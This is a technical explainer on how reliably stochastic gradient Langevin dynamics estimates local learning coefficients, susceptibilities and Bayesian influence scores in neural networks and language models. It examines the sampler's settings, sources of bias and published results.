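# How reliable are Langevin-sampling estimates of local posterior quantities in large language models?

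## What is being estimated, and how does the sampler estimate it?

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws random samples from a probability distribution by taking noisy gradient steps. Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh published it in 2011 as a way to do Bayesian statistics on large datasets with less computation. Since 2023, some researchers have used it to study individual trained neural networks. They draw many altered copies of a network from a distribution centred on its trained weights, then average over the copies to estimate three kinds of quantity. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how complex the trained solution is. A susceptibility measures how some property of the model would respond to a shift in the training data. A Bayesian influence score measures how much one training example affects one prediction. Researchers have now computed these estimates in language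 models with billions of parameters, where nobody knows the true values.

Sumio Watanabe developed the underlying mathematics, singular learning theory, from 2001 on. It is a theory of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to estimate the theory's central quantity for a single trained network with SGLD. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defined susceptibilities for language models, and *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defined influence scores for individual checkpoints. Many of these authors work at the research organisation Timaeus or the University of Melbourne, so the methods and many of the tests come from one connected group.

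### Weights, loss and flat directions

A language model is a function with d adjustable numbers, its weights w. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss on example i, ℓ_i(w), is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The average loss over n examples is L_n(w). Training lowers L_n by gradient descent and ends at weights w*.

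The loss is like a landscape over d-dimensional space, with w* at or near the bottom of a valley. In a textbook statistical model the valley is a bowl, and any small move changes the predictions and raises the loss. In neural networks, some moves leave the predictions unchanged. For example, many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights leading into such a unit and halving those leading out gives a network that computes exactly the same function. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives a smaller example with two weights u and v and a loss of (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the valley is a trench with a level floor. Statisticians call a model with such trenches singular.

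### The local learning coefficient

Choose a small tolerance δ and measure the volume V(δ) of all weight settings near w* whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than δ. (Most authors write ε for this tolerance, but ε is also the usual letter for the sampler's step size.) As δ shrinks, so does the volume, and Watanabe proved that it follows the law

V(δ) ≈ c · δ^λ · (log 1/δ)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The whole number m, its multiplicity, is often 1, and then the logarithm drops out.

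For a single weight u with loss u², the loss stays below δ when |u| is below δ^(1/2). This interval has length 2δ^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With loss u⁴, the interval has length 2δ^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. Reducing δ by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. A weight that does not affect the loss contributes 0. When the loss is a sum of such terms in separate weights, the exponents add, so a quadratic bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, and each flatter direction lowers the total. The loss (u + v)² involves two weights but has λ = 1/2, because it varies in only one direction. The exponents do not always add, though. Lau and colleagues give the loss u²v⁴, for which λ is 1/4 rather than 3/4, because the two weights multiply each other and the flatter factor determines λ.

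When m = 1, λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify where the acceptable settings lie in weight space when an already small tolerance is halved.

Counting parameters cannot distinguish one solution from another, because it assigns the value d/2 to every solution of every network of a given size. The count also doesn't reflect what a network has learned, since engineers can often remove many weights, or train a much smaller network to imitate the large one, with little loss in performance.

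The next candidate is the Hessian, the matrix H of second derivatives of the loss. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) gives the volume of a bowl as roughly |det H|^(−1/2) · δ^(d/2), so the determinant distinguishes wide bowls from narrow ones. But one direction that is flat to second order makes the determinant zero, and the formula then gives an infinite volume. The Hessian also can't distinguish a weight with loss u⁴ from a weight that does nothing, because its entry is zero for both. And it changes under the ReLU rescaling described above, although the function stays the same. Lau and colleagues prove that λ does not change under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Their proof covers the exponent in the limit of small δ, but not the volume at any particular δ, and a sampler always works at some finite tolerance.

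Watanabe's theorems show that, to leading order, Bayesian learning with n examples favours the region of weight space with the lowest n·L_n(w*) + λ log n. Between regions of equal loss, it favours the one with the smaller λ. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, notes that the theory applies exactly to Bayesian learning but not directly to the stochastic gradient descent that trains real networks.

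The complexity that λ measures also depends on how the model uses its weights. Lau and colleagues construct a one-weight model that blends a simple function with a random lookup table, in proportions w⁸ and 1 − w⁸. The simple function has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16, so the lookup table is the simpler solution by this measure. They consider the example contrived, and it probably is, but it shows that λ doesn't measure complexity in an absolute sense.

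### The localized posterior

Nobody can measure V(δ) directly in a space of a billion dimensions. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, describe the two substitutions that make the problem tractable. A smooth factor exp(−nβ L_n(w)) replaces the sharp cut-off at δ: it makes high-loss settings improbable instead of forbidden, and nβ plays the part of 1/δ. A Gaussian factor centred on w* replaces the boundary of the neighbourhood. Together they give the localized posterior,

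p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|² ).

The local posterior favours weight settings with low loss that are close to w*. The scaled inverse temperature nβ sets how much the loss counts, and the localization strength γ sets how strongly draws are pulled towards w*. In a direction that does not affect the loss, draws spread with standard deviation 1/√γ. When β = 1 and the loss is a negative log-probability, this is the ordinary Bayesian posterior under an unusual prior belief that the weights are near where training ended.

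Lau and colleagues, Baker and colleagues and most later authors use this form, among them *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which applies it to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. The notation still needs care when comparing numbers:

- Where an author or a code library leaves out the half and writes γ|w − w*|², a stated γ of 100 corresponds to 200 in the γ/2 convention.
- *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives the variance σ² of the Gaussian, so γ = 1/σ².
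- Ji and colleagues write τ for nβ and give a radius r, with γ = 1/r², in units of the typical size of the weights in each matrix.
- Adam and colleagues define L_n as a sum over examples and not an average, so their β stands where others have nβ.
- Lau and colleagues first use γ for the radius of a ball, where larger means looser, and then for the strength of the pull, where larger means tighter.

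### One step of the sampler

SGLD starts at w* and repeats the update

w_(t+1) = w_t − (ε/2) · [ nβ ∇L_m(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*) ] + noise, with noise ~ N(0, ε).

L_m is the loss on a random mini-batch of m examples, and ∇L_m is its gradient, the direction of steepest increase. The first term in the bracket moves the weights downhill, as in training, by an amount proportional to nβ. The second pulls each weight back towards its trained value, in proportion to its distance from that value. The last term adds an independent random number with variance ε to every weight. Without this noise, the chain would move to a low point and stay there.

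The step size ε sets both the coefficient of the gradient, ε/2, and the variance of the noise, ε. This pairing makes the output a sample from the posterior. Hitchcock and Hoogland trace it to the Langevin diffusion, a continuous random motion with drift ½∇log p(w) that, if left to run, visits each region in proportion to its probability under p. SGLD replaces the continuous motion with finite steps and the full gradient with a mini-batch estimate, and each replacement introduces some error.

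For its language-model experiments, *Patterning* (2026) lists nβ = 30, γ = 300 and ε = 0.0003, with four chains of 300 draws each. A chain is one run of the sampler, and a draw is one recorded weight setting. In the update above, these numbers give a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.0045, a pull that removes 4.5% of each weight's displacement, and a random kick with standard deviation 0.017. In a direction that does not affect the loss, the kicks and pull balance after a few dozen steps, giving a standard deviation close to the intended 1/√300, or 0.058. The discrete update makes the variance 2.3% too large, and this excess grows with the step size.

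Many recent papers, including *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), use preconditioned SGLD, which adapts each weight's step size based on recent gradient sizes, as the RMSProp optimizer does. The preconditioning doesn't change the target distribution.

### From draws to a learning coefficient

Given draws w_1, …, w_T, the LLC estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · [ average of L_n(w_t) over the draws − L_n(w*) ].

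It is how much the loss rises when the weights move about at random, multiplied by nβ. That such a simple average should recover a volume exponent is not obvious, but in one dimension it takes two lines to show. Suppose the loss is u^k, with k even, and the draws follow exp(−τu^k) with τ = nβ and no pull. Integrating u · d/du exp(−τu^k) by parts gives

k · τ · E[u^k] = 1, so τ · E[u^k] = 1/k.

The result is 1/2 for u² and 1/4 for u⁴, the same values the volumes gave. Multiplying the loss by a constant does not change the result, so steep and shallow parabolas both give 1/2.

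For general models, Watanabe proved that the estimator is unbiased in the limit of large n if β is proportional to 1/log n and the draws are confined to a bounded neighbourhood in which w* is a minimum. In practice, a Gaussian pull replaces the bounded neighbourhood, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the resulting coefficient equals the LLC, under conditions on γ that they leave to future work. People also often use a temperature other than the prescribed one. For a million examples, β = 1/log n gives an nβ of about 72,000, whereas *Patterning* uses 30.

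In practice the sampler also saves computation by reusing the mini-batch losses already computed for the gradient. It discards the burn-in, the early part of each chain before the loss levels off. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of each chain in their experiments on deep linear networks, which multiply matrices with no nonlinearity in between.

### Why a covariance predicts a response to data

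Susceptibilities and influence scores both rest on one identity. Give each training example j its own weight ρ_j, and consider the posterior

p_ρ(w) ∝ exp( −β Σ_j ρ_j ℓ_j(w) ) · π(w),

where π contains the Gaussian pull. Setting every ρ_j to 1 returns the localized posterior. Let φ be an observable, meaning any number computed from the weights, such as the loss on a benchmark or on one sentence. Its posterior average is a ratio, E[φ] = N/Z, with

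N = ∫ φ · exp(−β Σ_j ρ_j ℓ_j) · π dw and Z = ∫ exp(−β Σ_j ρ_j ℓ_j) · π dw.

Differentiating with respect to ρ_i brings down a factor −βℓ_i inside each integral. The quotient rule then gives

dE[φ]/dρ_i = −β · ( E[φ ℓ_i] − E[φ] E[ℓ_i] ) = −β · Cov(φ, ℓ_i).

So one can find out how the average of φ would respond to more weight on example i, without changing any data, by checking whether φ and ℓ_i rise and fall together as the model's weights fluctuate. Physicists call this the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. Elliott and Murfet (2026) also trace it through several decades of Bayesian statistics in their primer, *Susceptibilities and Patterning*. They stress that the data-weight version is exact and needs no large-n limit or assumption about the shape of the valley.

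The Bayesian influence function (BIF) is this derivative without the factor β:

BIF(i, φ) = −Cov(ℓ_i, φ).

If φ is the loss on a query sentence and the covariance is positive, giving example i more weight lowers that loss. Kreer and colleagues computed such scores between individual tokens in the open language model Pythia-2.8B. The strongest correlations were between words and their translations ("She" and "elle") and between digits and their spellings. Classical influence functions estimate a similar effect by inverting the Hessian, which has no inverse when the valley has flat directions. The covariance still exists in that case.

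A susceptibility describes a shift of the whole data distribution. Mix a fraction h of new data, say code from GitHub, into the original data. The loss becomes L + h·ΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. The same differentiation, divided by nβ, gives the definition of Baker and colleagues:

χ = (1/nβ) · dE[φ]/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

When the new data is a single token in its context, the result is a per-token susceptibility, −Cov(φ, ℓ_i − L). This is an influence score except that the average loss is subtracted, and the two methods differ mostly in their choice of φ. Baker and colleagues set φ to the rise in loss when only one component's weights change, such as those of an attention head (a unit that carries information between positions in the text). The average of this φ, multiplied by nβ, is a learning coefficient for the component, so the susceptibility measures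 how the component's complexity would respond to different data.

### One set of draws, three numbers

All three estimates come out of the same record of losses.

| Quantity | What one records at each draw | What one computes |
|---|---|---|
| LLC | the average loss | nβ times the mean rise above the loss at w* |
| Susceptibility | the observable and the loss difference between two datasets | minus their covariance over the draws |
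| BIF | the loss on each training example and the observable | minus their covariance over the draws |

Kreer and colleagues run the model on all training and query examples at each draw, store the losses, and compute every pairwise score from them. Component susceptibilities require somewhat more sampling, because an observable confined to one attention head needs a chain that moves only that head's weights. Baker and colleagues run one such chain for each component, using the same kind of sampler.

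All the scores are computed from the same draws, so they share the same sampling errors. A chain that drifts into a bad region damages every entry of an influence matrix, and agreement between an LLC estimate and a susceptibility from the same run doesn't independently confirm either. But sampling errors don't affect all the estimates equally. Where the loss is roughly quadratic, a direction with curvature μ contributes to a covariance in proportion to 1/(nβμ + γ), so the flattest directions count most, provided the observable and the example's loss vary along them. Those directions contribute almost nothing to the LLC. A sampler that handles the steep directions well but the flat ones badly can therefore produce a good LLC estimate and poor covariances.

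### Three ways to be wrong

The sampler can bias the estimate because its draws may not follow the localized posterior. Finite steps distort the distribution, mini-batches add noise that the formula does not account for, and a chain that stops early has not spread out yet. Lau and colleagues found that too small a step or too short a chain leads to underestimates, and too large a step to overestimates or numerical overflow. No theorem rules out worse errors. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the standard convergence proofs for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows away from the minimum, and that even a deep linear network violates this assumption, because with N layers its loss is a polynomial of degree 2N. Other proofs show that the full-gradient version of the algorithm diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly. Hitchcock and Hoogland describe why SGLD nevertheless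 gives good local measurements in practice as "an open theoretical problem".

**Sampling noise** is the error from taking too few draws. Consecutive draws are correlated, so they carry less information than the same number of independent draws. With the *Patterning* settings in the plain update and one draw recorded per step, 300 draws estimate the average position of a flat weight about as well as seven independent draws would. Taking more draws reduces this error, but it doesn't correct a bias caused by the step size or a badly chosen target.

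The sampler may work perfectly on a distribution that does not answer the question. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that β and γ are part of the definition of the posterior and that there is no rigorous account of how to choose them. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a parabola with curvature 10 contributes exactly 1/4 to the LLC estimate, which is what a u⁴ direction contributes to the true coefficient, and no number of draws would separate the two. Ji and colleagues report a more drastic case in Pythia-1B. Under standard localization, the draws move each weight by several times its own size and change the model's predictions, while a pull strong enough to preserve the predictions leaves only the Gaussian prior, with no information about the loss. The theory also requires the trained weights to sit at a minimum, and they may not. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the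 Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) concede that they have no clear way to check this, and claim only that their estimates put attention heads in the right order. Finally, the covariance identity is exact, but it describes the average over a posterior, whereas retraining on changed data produces a single new network by gradient descent.

The usual check is to run several chains and compare them. This detects sampling noise but can entirely miss sampler bias and a wrong target, since every chain uses the same step size and γ. Chains can also agree closely just because they have barely moved from w*, where they all start. Detecting sampler bias requires a model whose λ is known exactly, and detecting a wrong target requires outside evidence, such as how the model behaved after retraining.

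## How do the sampler's settings change the answer?

The sampler has at least six settings: nβ, γ, the step size ε, the length of each chain, the burn-in and the mini-batch size. Changing nβ or γ changes the correct answer because they define the target distribution, while the other four can affect only the error in the estimate.

*Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the settings in the same way. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) writes the estimate as the target value for the chosen temperature and localization, plus a separate term for each of the sampler's errors.

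In practice, one setting can belong to both groups. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026), which compares LLC estimates with a cheaper measure, uses the default temperature in devinterp, a code library by Timaeus and its collaborators. That default is nβ = B/ln B, where B is the batch size, so a batch of 64 gives nβ = 15 and a batch of 1,024 gives 148. A user who enlarges the batch to reduce noise therefore also changes the target, perhaps without noticing.

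### What γ and nβ select

The effect of γ and nβ is easiest to see when the loss near w* is a bowl. In coordinates aligned with the axes of the bowl, a displacement x raises the loss by ½ Σ μ_i x_i², where μ_i is the curvature in direction i. The localized posterior is then

p(x) ∝ exp( −½ Σ (nβμ_i + γ) x_i² ).

Each coordinate is an independent Gaussian with variance 1/(nβμ_i + γ), so the average rise in loss is ½ Σ μ_i/(nβμ_i + γ). Multiplying by nβ gives the LLC estimate:

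λ̂ = ½ Σ nβμ_i / (nβμ_i + γ).

Ji and colleagues also use this formula, and note that it is half of what David MacKay in 1992 called the effective number of well-determined parameters. Each direction contributes between 0 and ½. The contribution is nearly ½ when the direction's curvature is far above γ/nβ, and almost 0 when it is far below.

For example, a model with three directions, of curvature 100, 1 and 0.01, has a true coefficient of 3/2 because none of the directions is flat. With nβ = 30, the estimate depends on γ as follows.

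| Curvature μ | Contribution at γ = 300 | Contribution at γ = 1 | True contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.484 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.115 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.5 |

No sampling error enters this table: with the tighter pull, a perfect sampler would return 0.50.

The formula depends on nβ and γ only through their ratio. The estimate would rise to 1.45 if γ were lowered to about 0.03, or if γ stayed at 300 and nβ were raised to 270,000. Neither option is attractive. With γ at 0.03, draws have a standard deviation of more than 5 in any direction that doesn't affect the loss. That is far larger than a typical network weight, and the bowl is unlikely to describe the loss that far out. An nβ of 270,000 is well above the value from Watanabe's theorem, which is about 72,000 for a million examples and would give only 1.35 with γ at 300.

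A strong pull (large γ) hides the shallow directions, but it also reduces the number of steps the sampler needs, which probably explains why people like it. In the plain update, the total restoring force in a direction is κ = nβμ + γ. The chain diverges if ε exceeds 4/κ in the steepest direction, while the flattest direction needs about 1/(εκ) steps to spread out. The number of steps therefore grows with the ratio of the largest κ to the smallest. In the example, this ratio is 11 at γ = 300, about 2,300 at γ = 1, and about 9,000 at the settings that would give 1.45.

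When nβ/γ is very small, every term in the sum is far from saturation, and the estimate becomes ½(nβ/γ) Σ μ_i, which is the total curvature multiplied by a constant the user chose. This may well be useful, but it doesn't count directions, and an ordinary calculation of the Hessian's trace would give it without sampling.

Influence scores and susceptibilities depend on the same two settings, and changing them can change the ranking. To leading order, the covariance between the losses on two sentences is Σ g_i g′_i/(nβμ_i + γ), where g and g′ are the gradients of the two losses and μ_i is the curvature in direction i. Suppose nβ = 30, and each of two training examples overlaps with a query in only one direction. Example A overlaps in a direction of curvature 100, with gg′ = 100, and example B in a direction of curvature 0.01, with gg′ = 5. At γ = 300, the covariances are 0.030 for A and 0.017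 for B, so A looks more influential. At γ = 1, they are 0.033 and 3.8, so B looks more than 100 times as influential as A. When γ is very large, the score reduces to the dot product of the two gradients divided by γ, which can be computed without a sampler.

Multiplying nβ and γ by the same factor divides all of these leading-order covariances by that factor, so their ranking stays the same. This rescaling is harmless for patterning, which inverts a matrix of susceptibilities to get training weights, because the user tunes the overall strength of the reweighting anyway. That tuning can't correct for a change in the ratio of nβ to γ, which alters the relative sizes of the matrix entries.

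### Errors from the step size and the batch

Cai calculates the step-size error exactly for a single weight u with loss u², where the true coefficient is ½. In Cai's units the step is η, which is half the ε used here, and a stands for η·nβ. The gradient of u² is 2u, so each step multiplies u by (1 − 2a) and adds noise of variance 2η. (The pull is too weak to matter in this example.) Once the chain has settled, its variance V must reproduce itself from one step to the next:

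V = (1 − 2a)² V + 2η, which gives nβ·V = 1/(2(1 − a)).

The LLC estimate, on the left side of the last equation, approaches 0.5 as a goes to zero, but it is 0.526 at a = 0.05 and 0.556 at a = 0.10. Cai ran the sampler at these two settings and measured 0.5275 ± 0.0061 and 0.5549 ± 0.0040. The chain very accurately samples a distribution that is slightly too wide, so a longer run at a = 0.05 would estimate 0.526 more precisely but never reach 0.5.

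For a general bowl with the pull included, the same algebra shows that each direction's contribution is multiplied by 1/(1 − εκ/4), so the error is largest in the steepest directions. With the *Patterning* settings (nβ = 30, γ = 300, ε = 0.0003), the plain update would inflate the contribution of a direction with curvature 100 by 33%, and would diverge in any direction with curvature above about 430. In the three-direction example, the estimate would be 0.65 instead of 0.50, which is closer to the true coefficient of 1.5 only because one error partly offsets another.

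Cai also tried the loss u²v², whose minima form a cross rather than a point. The theoretical coefficient is again ½, but numerical integration gives a target of 0.430 at the experiment's finite temperature and localization (nβ = 10,000 and a Gaussian of width 2). The chains ran for 100,000 steps at each step size.

| Scaled step size a | LLC estimate, using the exact loss |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.31 ± 0.80 |
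| 0.001 | 0.30 ± 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.35 ± 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 ± 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 ± 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 ± 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.57 ± 0.14 |

The estimate at the smallest step size is much too high, most likely because the chain started partway up the valley wall and had not finished coming down. At larger steps, the estimate rises steadily with step size and passes through the correct 0.43 between 0.05 and 0.1. Cai chose 0.05 because the five trials agreed best there. The estimate closest to the theoretical ½ comes from a = 0.5, which Cai classes as severely unstable. Closeness to a theoretical value is therefore weak evidence that the sampler is working, unless one also knows what value to expect at that temperature.

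Mini-batches also widen the distribution, because choosing examples at random adds noise beyond what the sampler intends. The ratio of this extra noise's variance to that of the intended noise is ε(nβ)²s²/(4m), where m is the batch size and s² is how much the gradient varies between examples. In a well-fitted model, s² is about equal to the curvature μ. For μ = 100, a batch of 64 and the *Patterning* settings, the ratio is 11%. Raising nβ tenfold requires a step about ten times smaller to keep the chain stable, and the ratio still grows tenfold unless the batch does too, so sampling at a high nβ takes a lot of compute.

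A high nβ also magnifies any error in the baseline loss L_n(w*), because the estimator multiplies the difference of losses by nβ. Cai shows this by replacing the true baseline in the u² example with the lowest noisy loss seen along the chain. The baseline shifts by only about 0.001, but at nβ = 10,000 the estimate is 11.0 instead of 0.5.

### One network, many estimates

Cullen and colleagues tested how much the sampler's settings matter on a trained network. They study grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and much later, often suddenly, begins to generalize. Their networks have two layers, square the hidden activations, and learn to add numbers modulo a prime. For this test, they trained one such network, held it fixed, and estimated its LLC repeatedly while varying only γ and the sampler's step size.

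In one paper, the estimates differed by orders of magnitude across sampler settings. At each of several step sizes, the estimate had a log-linear relationship with γ, the strength of the pull toward the sampler's starting point. The paper attributes this relationship to the sampler reaching a larger volume of weight space as the pull weakens.

The quadratic formula suggests that lowering γ raises the estimate because it lowers the threshold γ/nβ, so more directions count. If the curvatures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold cut in γ adds the same number of directions. If there are many more shallow directions than steep ones, the estimate grows as a power of 1/γ. In either case, a steady trend means the estimate has not converged anywhere in the sweep, so no value of γ in that range gives the network's learning coefficient.

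Cullen and colleagues have a formula for the true coefficient of their networks, but they don't compare the values of their estimates with it. They fix the sampler's settings across all runs and treat the absolute values as meaningful only up to an unknown scale. They find that the estimate rises in proportion to the network's width and to the prime, as the formula predicts. This is a reasonable way to use the estimator, but it gives up the claim that the output is λ.

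### Settings in published work

Researchers use widely different sampler settings. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates the LLC of a tiny network that learns modular addition. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) compute susceptibilities for a transformer that models patterns of occupied sites on a grid, in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* covers the Pythia family of open language models. The fourth column of the table gives the curvature at which a direction contributes half its full share.

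| Source and model | nβ | γ | γ/nβ | Chains and draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superposition as Lossy Compression*: about 4,300 weights | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 chains, 500 draws |
| Cullen and colleagues: about 163,000 weights at width 1,024 | 30 | 5 | 0.17 | 3 chains of 600 |
| *Patterning*: small language model | 30 | 300 | 10 | 4 chains of 300 |
| Hitchcock and colleagues: 15 million weights | 50 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 12 chains of 512 |
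| *Compressibility Measures Complexity*: Pythia, 14 million to 6.9 billion weights | 30 | 300 | 10 | 4 chains of 200 steps, or 100 from 1 billion weights up |

*Patterning in Practice* appears to use an nβ of about 300 for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model. The paper gives the product of β and the reweighting strength as 1.0 to 1.4. If those figures belong to its two main experiments, which use strengths of 250 and 350, then β is 0.004. Multiplying that by the 74,508 training pairs gives an nβ of about 300.

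The threshold in the table varies by a factor of 1,000. Part of this variation is justified, because the models differ in their losses and typical weight sizes, so a curvature of 1 does not mean the same thing in each. But the variation also means that LLC values from different papers are not comparable, even roughly, unless someone has worked out the conversion. Comparisons within the Pythia family are fairer because the settings are the same across model sizes, but they are still imperfect, since a pull of 300 holds a small weight more loosely, relative to its size, than a large one.

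Chain length can also limit how far the weights move, as γ is meant to. Hitchcock and colleagues use preconditioned SGLD with a step size of 10⁻⁷ and a very weak pull. If their preconditioner has the standard form, it can enlarge the step for a weight with almost no gradient by at most a factor of 1,000, to 10⁻⁴. Such a weight would need about 20,000 steps to reach its intended spread, but each chain runs for 10,240, of which the first 9,728 are burn-in. These weights would therefore still be spreading when recording starts, and how far they spread would depend more on the number of steps than on γ. The estimates may still be useful, because the model learned faster when they retrained it on data that their susceptibilities favoured.

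### How people choose the settings

Researchers usually try a grid of values, plot the loss along each chain, and pick a setting at which the loss rises from its starting value and then levels off. They do this mainly to avoid numerical problems. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) gives this reason for its tuning and uses four different combinations of settings across five experiments. The step sizes range from 0.00001 to 0.003, and γ is 5 in one experiment and 1 in the rest, so comparing LLC values between those experiments would be risky.

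*Superposition as Lossy Compression* used a five-by-five grid to look for a region where the sampler was stable and the estimate did not depend on β. This is better than checking stability alone, because testing for independence from β also checks something about the target.

*Dead-Direction Signatures* has the strictest procedure of these. It runs a five-by-five grid over step size and γ on two checkpoints, one before grokking and one after. It discards any setting with a Gelman–Rubin statistic above 1.10 at either checkpoint. This statistic compares the spread between chains with the spread within them, and a value near 1 means the chains agree. Of the remaining settings, it picks the one with the lowest relative noise at its noisier checkpoint. Repeating the estimate with nine times as much computation gives the same before-to-after ratios, within the variation between random seeds.

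This is good practice for the step size and the chain length, but more doubtful for γ. A stronger pull makes chains settle faster and agree sooner, so a rule based on agreement will tend to select large values of γ, at which the estimate registers fewer directions. The rule would then be selecting which quantity to estimate by how easy it is to estimate. For one of the paper's tasks, an earlier round of tuning gave γ = 100 and the current rule gave γ = 1,000. By the quadratic formula, a change of that size can alter the estimate by up to a factor of ten.

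A flat loss trace shows that the chain has not diverged and that the steep directions have settled, but it shows much less about the shallow ones. In the earlier example of three directions with nβ = 30 and γ = 1, the direction of curvature 0.01 needs about 2,600 steps of the plain update at ε = 0.0003 to spread out. After 300 steps, it has added 0.013 to nβ times the loss, out of an eventual 0.115. The two steeper directions make the same quantity jump by about 1 from draw to draw, so the missing part would not be visible on a plot. The resulting error in the LLC is modest, but for covariances the shallow direction may be the most important of the three.

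A flat trace doesn't rule out step-size bias either. The u² chain with a = 0.10 is stationary, but its average is 11% too high. Every combination of γ and nβ also has some stationary distribution, so a good enough sampler will produce a flat trace for all of them.

### Is nβ a resolution dial?

Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet defend this dependence in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025). They decompose the distribution of sequences that a model learns into modes, which are patterns of larger or smaller amplitude, and show theoretically that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a threshold that depends on the data. The estimate then describes the geometry of a simplified distribution without those modes. On this view, an estimate at low nβ describes coarse structure, one at higher nβ includes finer detail, and neither is wrong. They also use the idea to explain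 why the estimates can be reliable when the trained weights aren't at a strict minimum.

The quadratic formula supports a simple version of this idea, in which γ/nβ is the limit of resolution. In the worked example, 0.50 is a fair description of a model in which only curvatures well above 10 matter. But readers can interpret an estimate this way only if the settings are reported, including γ and the units of the weights. A conclusion drawn at one setting also needs checking at others, unless there is a special reason to care about that one.

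If a model had some steep directions, some nearly flat ones and nothing in between, the estimate would stay constant over a wide range of settings, and the exact choice would hardly matter. Cai's u²v² example comes close to this. The estimate stays between 0.39 and 0.40 as the width of the Gaussian goes from 1 to 50, although the exact target still drifts slowly.

In Pythia-1B, by contrast, the curvature spectrum has no gap, and the count of directions never levels off. Ji and colleagues computed the spectrum for each of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, which gives the quadratic part of the LLC estimate at every temperature without sampling. In their relative units, the estimate is proportional to nβ/γ up to a ratio of about 10. Growth then slows, but between ratios of 10,000 and 1,000,000 the estimate still rises as the 0.6th power of the ratio, so a tenfold change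 in the setting multiplies the answer by about four.

This means that no temperature is the natural choice for this model. It doesn't contradict Chen and Murfet, whose claim is about insensitivity to what lies below the threshold. It is a problem, though, for a remedy described by Cullen and colleagues, which is to estimate the LLC at several temperatures, plot the results against 1/log(nβ), and extrapolate to infinite nβ. The extrapolation relies on a formula that holds only once the estimate is close to its limit, and an estimate that quadruples with each tenfold step in nβ is still far from that limit.

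The sampler's settings can change a study's conclusions as well as its numbers. Ji and colleagues had separately identified 26 components of Pythia-1B that help match brackets, and asked whether changes in a component's geometry during training correlate with changes in how much the model depends on it. For those 26 components, the median correlation is 0.56 using total curvature, which the estimate measures at a low ratio, but 0.09 using the estimate at a ratio of 1,000,000. For the other 118 components, the two settings give similar correlations, 0.49 and 0.47. Someone who used only the high ratio would have concluded that learning coefficients barely reflect the growth of this circuit.

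In a smaller network, Cai found that changing the width of the Gaussian greatly changed the size of the estimates but mostly preserved their pattern over training. The experiment followed five image classifiers through training, using a relative of the LLC, (nβ)² times the variance of the loss, corrected for mini-batch noise. Cai measured it at four widths, covering a factor of 64 in γ. At the fortieth pass through the data, the average value rose from 65 at the narrowest width to 840 at the widest. A large early fall and a late rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and width, with the one exception at the widest setting.

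## Does the sampler recover the true value where it is known?

Existing proofs that SGLD converges to the localized posterior rest on assumptions about the loss that deep networks violate. Researchers have therefore tested the sampler on the few models whose learning coefficient mathematicians can calculate.

### What the convergence proofs assume

Most proofs assume that the gradient is Lipschitz, meaning that moving the weights changes it by at most a constant times the distance moved. The gradient then grows at most linearly with distance from the minimum. Other proofs assume that some function with bounded second derivatives dominates the squared gradient. Such a function grows at most quadratically, so the gradient again grows at most linearly.

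Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate both conditions because their loss is a high-degree polynomial.

The sampler can diverge even with a single weight x and loss x⁴. Without the noise and the pull, and with ε·nβ = 0.01, each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.02x². Near zero this factor is slightly below 1, so the chain moves slowly towards zero. Beyond |x| = 10 the factor is below −1, so each step lands further from zero than the last. A chain that starts at 20 goes to −140, then to 54,740, then to about −3 trillion, and two steps later it exceeds the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold. The continuous Langevin diffusion would have come back from any of these points. A smaller step size moves the threshold outwards but doesn't remove it, and Gaussian noise will eventually carry the chain past it.

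The failure that the negative theorems say will eventually happen can take a very long time to occur. With nβ at 72,000, draws from this posterior have a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the danger point is more than 200 standard deviations away. This is probably why local sampling works in practice, but nobody has proved this for deep networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that a theorem for bounded weight spaces wouldn't explain their results either, because nothing confines their chains to a bounded region.

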